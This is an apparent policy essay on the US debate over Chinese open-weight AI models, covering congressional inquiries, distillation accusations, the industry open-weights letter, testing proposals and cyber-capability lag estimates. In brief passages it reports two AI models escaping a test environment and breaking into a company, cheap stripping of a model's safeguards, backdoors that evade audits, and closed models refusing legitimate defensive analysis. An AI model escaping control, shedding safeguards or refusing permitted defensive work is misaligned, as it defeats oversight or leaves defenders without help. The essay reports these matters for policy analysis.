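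However, these counts are worldwide, and a downloaded model may never be used in a business. The most downloaded model in Luong's list was a small ByteDance model for captioning videos, which is probably not the kind Cotton has in mind. Spending is no better a measure of business use, since a company can use a Chinese model heavily and pay its developer nothing, as Airbnb does.

The reasons for the growth are clearer than its size. Luong reports that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index, cost $4.81. Companies that wanted an open model also had few good American options. The highest-ranked American model was tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, released eleven days after the committees' report, has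 since narrowed the gap.

Chinese models are common in American companies, but nobody has measured how common. The best evidence on whether companies depend on them comes from DoorDash. It told the committees that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately. That is a nuisance for one company, and much less disruptive than replacing Huawei's equipment, which took years and billions of dollars.

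Cursor fits the comparison better. It has more than a million daily users and customers in over half of the Fortune 500, according to press reports the committees cite. Not all of them used Composer 2, but those who did could not have planned to replace a Chinese model they did not know they were using. This lack of knowledge is the strongest part of the adoption argument, and it supports the bill of materials more directly than it supports a ban.

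### Flaws, bias and the limits of audits

The committees warned Airbnb of three risks. First, Chinese models censor and slant their answers, because rules issued in 2023 require AI output to reflect "socialist core values". Second, the models are less secure. In tests, DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests more often than American ones did, and wrote worse code when prompts contained politically sensitive words. Third, companies that use the models through an API may expose their data to the Chinese state.

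Airbnb's case shows how hard it is to apply such a list to a particular company. The worry about APIs did not apply, because Airbnb's models run in the United States. The committees accept in their final report that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. The security tests in the letter were of DeepSeek's models, but Airbnb uses Qwen. The chairmen argued that Qwen must have "identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba is subject to the same censorship rules. That is a reason to test Qwen, but the chairmen had not shown that it would fail.

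Cotton's claim about hidden flaws is more cautious. He argues in the letter that backdoors "may" be present and that auditing gives only limited assurance, but he cites no case of a backdoor in a Chinese model. The worry is still reasonable, because a model with a backdoor may appear normal to an auditor who does not guess the trigger.

But the same is true of American models. If audits cannot clear any model, the buyer has to rely partly on trust in the developer, and the committees think Chinese developers are harder to trust. A 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", so even an honest developer might be unable to refuse an order to tamper with a model. This argument does not require evidence that tampering has happened, but it also does not show how likely tampering is, which an adopter would need to know before paying four times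 as much for another model.

The committees also found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other models, some from the same families that American companies use. The tenders are weak evidence of a flaw in the models, since any army can download them.

Public evidence on bias in Chinese models may be shrinking. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. The committee Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) links this to the centre's lack of a permanent head.

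### What Beijing could gain from dependence

Cotton wants the world to build on American models so that the United States can "set standards, norms, and dependencies", and fears that China will do so instead. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the strategy much as Cotton does, as a combination of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

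It is harder to say what Beijing could do with influence over standards. Luong gives two examples of techniques that DeepSeek helped to popularise and that leading models now use: running only the relevant part of a large model for each task, and having a model work through intermediate steps before answering. Developers everywhere have copied these techniques, but China has gained no power over those developers as a result.

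Control over the next version is a more practical source of influence. A company that has built its tools and fine-tuning around Qwen will want Qwen's successor. Alibaba could charge for it, or Beijing could forbid its export. The committees say Beijing has reportedly considered such a ban for the most advanced models. Moonshot already asks large hosts of Kimi K3 for a separate agreement. A company that depends on Qwen could keep running its old copy, but that copy would fall further behind every month. The threat would be most effective against companies that need the latest abilities and have no comparable model to move to.

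### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is often lawful, as the committees accept. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train smaller models built on Qwen, whose weights Alibaba had published. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the committees object to distillation that uses fake accounts or networks of intermediaries, evades restrictions on access, or breaks an American company's terms of service. These practices are not equally serious, since breaking terms of service may be only a breach of contract, while setting up thousands of fake accounts looks much more like fraud.

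In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting a total of more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the companies wanted to copy skills such as coding and the use of software tools. According to the committees' letter to Anysphere, one developer redirected half its traffic to a new American model within a day of the model's launch.

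On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told federal agencies in a memo that the campaigns were deliberate and on an industrial scale, and that there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" made this way. In July he said the government had information that Moonshot had run a covert distillation platform, used Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, and trained models on advanced chips it was not allowed to have. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing six leading Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

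The state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who call the investigation politically driven and warn that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. Both claims may be true, but neither addresses the accusation about fake accounts.

A better objection is that the developers may have gained little. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of Chinese and American policy, argues that the American companies' own figures show very modest access to their models, particularly by DeepSeek. Yusuf Mahmood, by contrast, told the select committee in April that people should increasingly see China's successes in AI in the context of a state-backed campaign of theft. Counting exchanges cannot settle this, because a few well-chosen answers may teach a model more than millions of routine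 ones. Chinese developers also have lawful sources of help. The committees cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling companies sell them about $500 million of training data a year.

The dispute matters to adopters mainly because of what the government might do next. The chairmen told DoorDash that evidence of improper distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code or any other defect. But it would make the developer a riskier supplier. The Treasury Secretary had already raised the possibility of sanctions, which might force a company that relied on Moonshot's models to replace them at short notice.

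American developers have tried to make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes changes Anthropic made in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. Mahmood's argument implies that Chinese models should now begin to fall behind. If they keep pace without access to American models or chips, the theft probably mattered less than Mahmood thinks.

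### Four measures that the administration dropped

Officials had considered acting against Chinese models well before Cotton wrote. In July 2026 Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* described four measures from the year before, relying on anonymous sources:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which names foreign parties to which exports need a licence.
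- The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory on threats from Chinese developers, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an executive order under which companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have turned its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

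Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four. By July 2026 some of them, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and officials more concerned with national security had gained influence. Officials had also recently become worried about AI hacking. Then Moonshot published Kimi K3, which was nearly as good as the leading American models.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, saw a commercial motive in the revival and accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. One of Axios's sources said these companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Anthropic and OpenAI do have a conflict of interest, since they supplied much of the early evidence on distillation and would gain customers from a ban, which is a good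 reason to want confirmation from someone else. The September advisory provides some, although the agencies that wrote it are not neutral about China either.

That advisory also resembles a measure dropped in 2025. The Entity List proposal had made less progress. CTB with Zhou Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation. Listing developers might achieve less than Axios's sources expected. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, yet Nvidia has adapted a Z.ai model and Hugging Face has used it.

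A formal ban may not be necessary. One source told Axios that procurement rules, the threat of listing and public pressure on companies were already having a slower but more lasting effect. The letters to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash are an example of such pressure. A company's lawyers may well decide that the savings on a coding model do not justify the risk of a congressional inquiry.

### Whether restrictions would stop attackers

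The committees' foreword describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees add that Z.ai's newest model can build complete cyberattacks without help, and that removing most of its safeguards cost an estimated $4,400. Bot Mutiny reports that the model then refused 3% to 6% of harmful requests, down from about 95%.

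Barring American contractors from using DeepSeek would not have protected the banks, because the attacker could download the weights without a US government contract. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

Cotton and the chairmen can reply that restrictions on lawful companies were never meant to stop attackers. Cotton wanted to protect government software and to send what the letter calls a "demand signal" to American developers, who would have more reason to build open models if contractors had to buy them. The chairmen told Anysphere they were concerned about the growing risk that American software would depend on Chinese models.

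This is a fair reply, but it means that the South Korean attacks are not evidence for the restrictions. They support better defences, which the committees recommend separately, and perhaps Cotton's chip controls, which cannot recall this model but might delay the next dangerous one.

Restrictions could even help attackers if imposed too early. The committees say that American cyber defenders should not have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and capable Chinese ones. Hugging Face faced roughly that choice when it investigated its own break-in in July, and used a Chinese model. A ban that covered critical infrastructure before a comparable American model was available would take Chinese models away from defenders while attackers kept their tools.

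## The case that open weights strengthen a country and its companies

On 24 July 2026, as officials in Washington discussed restricting Chinese models, 25 companies, investors and industry groups published an open letter defending open weights. Its first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is addressed to American policymakers and makes an economic case before discussing security.

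### What the signatories argue

The first argument is about access. A hospital or start-up that downloads a model does not have to train its own, and it can keep the most expensive closed models for the work that needs them. At the January 2026 prices Luong reported, a company that moved 80% of its work from GPT-5.2 to Kimi K2.5 would have cut its bill by about 60%, assuming both models used the same number of tokens.

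The second argument is that competition lowers prices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes how companies hosting the same open-weight model compete, pushing its price towards the cost of computing. That is good for adopters, but such a price does not pay for training, so the developer needs something else to sell.

Open weights also give customers more control over their data and models, so they keep what they have built if a supplier raises prices. The signatories connect this control with American "sovereignty", a word with several meanings.

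On security, supporters of open weights argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. In July, for example, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Brookings, Hugging Face's investigators turned to an open-weight model only after Claude Opus and Fable had refused much of the work, because their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. One case cannot show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic doubts that they do.

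The signatories also warn that a few closed models would become single points of failure. The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resembled such a failure, because companies that had built on them lost access. But open models can concentrate risk too, since the many models derived from Qwen could share a flaw in the original.

The letter's signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. The only misuse they discuss is hacking. They do not mention biological or chemical weapons, although OpenAI tested gpt-oss for both risks before publishing it.

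### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

The letter opens with the programmers who began sharing their code in the 1980s. Open-source software now supports most of the internet, and the signatories expect open models to become a similar shared foundation. They also believe openness made software safer and expect it to do the same for AI.

The economic half of the comparison between open-weight models and open-source software is fairly good. Brookings points to Linux and Android, two open operating systems on which companies have built very profitable businesses, though it calls the analogy imperfect. One difference is the cost of entry, since programmers can write useful software on ordinary computers but training a leading model takes a data centre.

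The safety half of the case is weaker because reviewers cannot read a model's weights the way they read source code. If a login page skips the password check when the username is "admin", a reviewer can find the line responsible, correct it and publish the correction. A model's weights contain no such line, so someone who suspects that a model writes insecure code for certain users has to run it on many requests and compare the answers. If the suspicion is right, the remedy is usually more training, which can also change other behaviour.

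In software terms, weights without the training data are closer to a finished program than to its source code. In a law review article, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI systems into components, each of which can be more or less open and has its own trade-offs. Publishing one component does not automatically bring the benefits of publishing another.

Outside scrutiny of open models has still found things worth knowing, nearly all of them by experiment:

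- Government testers found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute.
- The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the hacking skills of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models, as Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes.
- Most of the safeguards on Z.ai's newest model can be removed cheaply, as the House committees reported.

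Testers could have done most of the work behind the first two findings through an API, but the third required the weights. Only someone who has them can retrain the model freely and measure how much of its cautious behavior remains. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

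These are discoveries of weaknesses, but the letter's signatories claim that outsiders will also repair them. The signatories give no example of a flaw that outsiders found in an open model and then fixed for most of its users. A repair would be harder to spread than a software patch, because thousands of adopters may have fine-tuned their own copies.

### Who signed and what they sell

Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories, along with IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI and Google joined within about a day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories on the Friday, including OpenAI, while Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* says OpenAI and Google both joined on the Saturday. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open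 Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has the same text and more than 200 signatories, including Amazon. DoorDash had also signed by 28 July, three days before it received its letter from Congress.

Anthropic never signed. It published its own position on 27 July, denying that it had ever advocated a ban and asking for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models.

Most of the large signatories sell something people need more of when models are cheap. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big Nvidia customers, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, so users of open models could become more important to its sales. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out servers that can run any open model. Replit and DoorDash buy AI for their own products and want to pay less for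 it. Meta's main business is still advertising.

OpenAI fits this pattern least well, because it mainly sells access to closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which had to work closely with officials before it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, fears government control over which models companies may offer. Google's interests are also mixed, since open models compete with Gemini but bring customers to its cloud.

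These interests are a reason to check the letter's claims, but they also help explain who will pay for training. If competition among hosts leaves no profit in the model itself, the most reliable publishers of weights will be companies that profit from chips, servers or advertising. But their strategies could change, as Meta's did in 2025.

### American open models or access to Chinese ones

The letter does not mention China, as Shepard (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", which could mean restrictions on American developers, on American users of Chinese models, or both. This ambiguity let people who mainly want the United States to produce its own open models sign the same text as people who mainly want American companies to remain free to use Kimi and Qwen.

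Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that a ban on Chinese models would set "an awful precedent" and that the models' pressure on prices was welcome. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said only that more models are a good thing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, which Forlini read as opposition to a ban. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls a ban a mistake and wants America and its allies to build open models at scale instead.

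| Who | American open models | American companies' use of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Signed the letter | Opposes a ban |
| OpenAI | Signed the letter and publishes some weights | Favours wide access, without directly opposing a ban |
| Brookings | Wants more of them | Opposes a ban |
| Hsu | Wants more, built with allies | Opposes a ban |
| Manhattan Institute | Wants releases on a regular schedule | Worries about security and free speech, and wants American models to compete |
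| Cotton | Wants government support for them | Would forbid it to government contractors |
| House committees | Want a national initiative | Would forbid it in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure |

Even critics of Chinese models want American open models, so the dispute is over the right-hand column. The letter's arguments about price and choice apply at least as well to Chinese models, which were the best open models available when it appeared, but its arguments about American leadership do not support using them.

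The two aims can conflict. An American start-up will struggle to charge for a model when a Chinese company gives away a better one. But pressure from DeepSeek helped persuade OpenAI to resume publishing weights in 2025, which it might not have done in a protected market.

Brookings compares a ban with the heavy American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation at home, while Chinese makers took over markets elsewhere. This is a reasonable warning about the economic cost of a ban, but it does not address the security case. Brookings dismissed that case in August as having little or no evidence, before the joint advisory in September and the House committees' report in November.

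### Sacks's charge against the closed developers

David Sacks, an AI investor who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, charges that the leading closed developers want the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", as PPC Land quotes him. His charge has some support. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

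But OpenAI then signed the letter, and Anthropic said that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition and that it did not want such protection. These public statements make the charge hard to accept in its simplest form, though they don't show what the companies ask for in private.

Sacks had made a more defensible argument in March. In a podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), he criticised Anthropic for wanting to make companies get Washington's permission before releasing models. He said Anthropic's motives might be ideological, but the rule would still favour big companies because newcomers could not get over the barrier. His point about the rule's effect can be true even if everyone who proposes it is sincere.

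Benzinga (2026) reported that in August Sacks applied the same reasoning to a proposed industry body for AI safety standards. He expects the body's voluntary standards to become law and regulators to then apply the same requirements to open and closed models. A rule requiring developers to monitor users, for example, would be difficult for closed developers to follow and impossible for open ones. Whether such a rule would be unfair depends on how dangerous the model is, which Sacks does not address.

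### Proposals to get more American open models

The Manhattan Institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are one-off events that developers can't plan around. The leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation without being accused of forming a cartel. The institute proposes that, in return, any company using the safe harbour should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

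This would give adopters the regular supply they lack and give the companies something they want in return, but deciding what counts as capable is difficult. Last year's closed models, the obvious candidates, may already be out of date. In tests published by Amazon (2026) on a set of its private software tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6, ahead of the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Opus 4.8 (40.8). To win many users from Kimi, companies would have to publish newer models, and would give up more revenue by doing so.

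Other proposals put less of the burden on closed developers. In a second article, Hsu suggests that American developers make their open models run well on American hardware by working with the makers of serving software, and warns against broad export rules that would restrict those models while Chinese ones spread. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* recommends more support for open models alongside revised export controls. Hedlin wants safer open models to be a national priority.

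In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Williams (2026) warns that America's strategy of relying on having the most advanced models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Brookings adds that some uses favour models that run locally. A rescue drone, for example, cannot always wait for an answer from a distant data centre.

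### What had followed by December 2026

The clearest results came from companies. Reflection, a start-up backed by Nvidia and one of the first signatories, unveiled its first open-weight model, Beam, on 5 October. According to *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026), Beam targeted GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had replaced in August. Meta had withheld the weights of Muse Spark but now has an open version.

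Amazon's Ergo is much stronger than Muse Spark Open or Beam. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Amazon reports scores of 74.2 for Ergo, 56.6 for Muse Spark Open, 42.0 for Beam and 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's private sets of tasks but on only one of the nine public tests. Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, so other adopters may not see the same advantage. Amazon also optimised Ergo for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes doubts about how easily customers will be able to run it elsewhere at first.

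The government's main concession came in August, when the White House decided to exempt open models from its voluntary safety review of advanced AI, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, specifies that the exemption was for American companies' models. A commentator in Tech Policy Press, who also opposes a ban, thought the industry's campaign had "overshot its mark", because a good argument against banning open models does not justify exempting them from safety requirements.

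Public money has gone mostly to science. The letter asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and for shared datasets and tools. Three days earlier, Kratsios and Vought (2026), in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, had told federal agencies to plan for some of this in their 2028 budgets. They asked for wider access to computing, scientific datasets, and AI models that researchers could share in fields such as fusion and biotechnology. But they did not want the main federal AI programme to crowd areas "where private capital is already abundant", which probably rules out paying for a general-purpose rival to Kimi. According to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, the government also pledged $5 billion for AI in science but expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027.

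A bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). No comparable step is visible in procurement. In November the House committees were still recommending an American open-weight initiative, which suggests they did not think one existed. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

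The administration also missed a chance to make open models an explicit priority. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, lists 14 areas of critical technology. The list includes digital assets and brain-computer interfaces, but open-weight models are not among the twelve subfields under AI and autonomy. Stan (2026) pointed out the omission in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

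The strategy tells agencies where to concentrate their research but gives them no reason to prefer a project that publishes its weights. That doesn't amount to a rejection of open weights. The list includes "foundation models", which covers both open and closed models, and the White House describes the subfields as examples, not a complete list. Open weights are also a way of releasing a technology, not a technology. A separate plan for AI, which Stan noted was still to come in August, would be a more natural place to tell agencies to prefer open-weight projects.

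## The case for judging models by capability, not by origin or openness

Senator Cotton wants to restrict models because they are Chinese, and the White House exempted models from a safety review because they are open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would look first at what a model can do. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, he proposed requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin.

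Amodei has two worries, and open weights matter to only one of them. His main worry is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. This risk doesn't depend on whether the weights are published, since the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security ministry. His secondary worry is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will act in ways their developers did not intend (alignment problems). Open weights may raise this risk, since nobody can monitor the use of a published model or take it back.

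Amodei asks for three measures. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and stop them from being smuggled there. It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Developers should have to test capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

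He thinks banning American companies from using Chinese models would not slow the Chinese army, and would not stop attackers either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

Origin still matters in this plan, though not in the testing. An American company could use the next Kimi if it passed the tests, even though the American government had tried to make that model harder to build. The two policies are compatible, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to see the tester as neutral. That is a problem for Amodei, who says testing has to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

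### What would follow from a test

Amodei does not say how capable "sufficiently capable" is, or what should happen to a model that fails. Other proposals are more specific.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would make passing tests a condition of entry to the American market. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and the government could withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw. China could hardly object to the principle, because any developer, foreign or domestic, must show the Cyberspace Administration of China that a model meets the country's content rules before offering it to the Chinese public.

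Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, also proposes starting with tests, but as a step toward restrictions. The government would publish results and write standards, which cloud hosts and large customers would adopt voluntarily and federal buyers would later require. The evidence would eventually justify limits on particular models and uses. The tests would cover backdoors and hijacking, but also "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary", and the author expects that no Chinese model would come close to passing. The ideological test doesn't measure capability, because a model that is useless to a hacker could still fail it for repeating Beijing's account of Tiananmen Square.

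Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose tiers of release. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that withholds the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any tier. In a later article, the centre keeps this approach, with stricter conditions for more advanced systems.

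| Proposal | What testers would look for | What the result would decide | Where the developer's country matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Cyber, biological and alignment risks | Not specified | Chip sales and distillation |
| Just Security on market access | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control | Whether anyone may offer the model in the United States | Nowhere |
| Just Security on restrictions | Security flaws, backdoors, ideological alignment | Standards first, then limits on models and uses | In the tests, and in separate action against Chinese developers |
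| Özcan and colleagues | Help with specific threats | Who may have the weights | Nowhere |

The tiers are the only one of these designs made specifically for open weights, but if one credentialed researcher leaks the file, everyone has it. Vetting therefore has to work every time, which is hard once hundreds of laboratories have copies. A sandbox is safer but less useful to researchers who need to retrain the model freely.

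### Whether Anthropic is protecting its business

Anthropic's refusal to sign the industry letter fuelled accusations by David Sacks and others that the company was using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

The New York Times gave the critics more evidence in a report the weekend before Amodei's statement. A Chinese summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI游说美国限制中国开源模型，黄仁勋马斯克公开反对* (2026), states in its headline that OpenAI lobbied for limits on Chinese open models, but its text attributes private lobbying for restrictions to allies of OpenAI. It cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators in Washington and expressed concern about such models. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays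 further reporting by the Times that the administration had considered sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley objected.

If the five sources are right, both companies told officials that Chinese open models worried them, but that doesn't show that Anthropic asked for a ban. Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. This doesn't rule out lobbying against Chinese developers in other ways, two of which he openly supports, so the report and his denial can both be true. A record of what Anthropic's staff asked for in those meetings would settle the matter, but neither account provides one.

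OpenAI's position is similar. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban, and a spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". Neither remark covers what OpenAI's allies may have asked for.

The Just Security article on market access argues that under Anthropic's policy the government could approve open models from Mistral, Nvidia or Google while using unproven allegations of distillation to exclude Chinese ones. Amodei asks for "policy interventions" against distillation without naming them, so his statement does not rule this out. Sanctions on Moonshot, for example, might make Kimi unusable for American companies no matter how well it did on safety tests.

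Self-interest is a weaker explanation for his support for testing, because Anthropic's own models would have to pass. In Massachusetts, the company backed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general seek penalties. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version, according to Axios. The rule might still suit Anthropic, because a large company can bear the cost of testing more easily than a small one. That advantage would depend mainly on the threshold for testing. If only the most capable models had to be tested, few start-ups would be affected.

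### How far open models trail in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test behind that figure. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and some that normally take a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI then looked for a closed model that had done about as well as the open-weight one and counted the months between their release dates.

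In October, Barry used a different measure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which rates models' hacking ability. Barry worked out when the best closed models had reached the top open model's score.

| Estimate | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
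| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July. Epoch used different tests and a newer open model, so we can't conclude from its higher figure that the gap widened after July.

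The lag might have widened in April, though, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, think one open model has. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they report that GLM-5.3 can build a complete attack on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is a shorter gap than Epoch's estimate. But two models can share an ability without being equally good at it, so I would not read this as a third estimate of the lag.

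Price matters as well as capability. AISI put the cost of one attempt on the simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as the others, but a criminal looking for the weakest of several hundred companies may still prefer it.

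### What attackers and defenders gain

The lag helps defenders who can act before it ends. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Somebody then has to fix each vulnerability, and users have to install the fix. A hospital that needs nine months to replace an old system gains little from a six-month lag.

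Even a security fix can help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to the Firefox browser's code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study a change to work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A user could lose files and saved passwords just by loading a malicious page. An attack like this doesn't require the most capable model, because the fix already shows where the flaw is. Mozilla could ship updates sooner, but it would have to do so for every security fix, because one late update could be enough for an attacker.

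The best evidence from real attacks is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published on 24 November 2026. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its explanation that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Security teams had originally built the hacking tools to test their own defences. The resellers provide illicit access to models through an API, so open weights account for only part of the rise.

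The agency also found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new ability. Organisations that already install updates promptly and check who can log in can manage this change, but those that had neglected such precautions without consequence are in trouble.

Defenders can use cheap models too, but NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* points out that they can't use AI in the same way attackers can. The main reason is probably that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another one, but a defender whose agent crashes the company's own server has caused the kind of outage the agent was meant to prevent.

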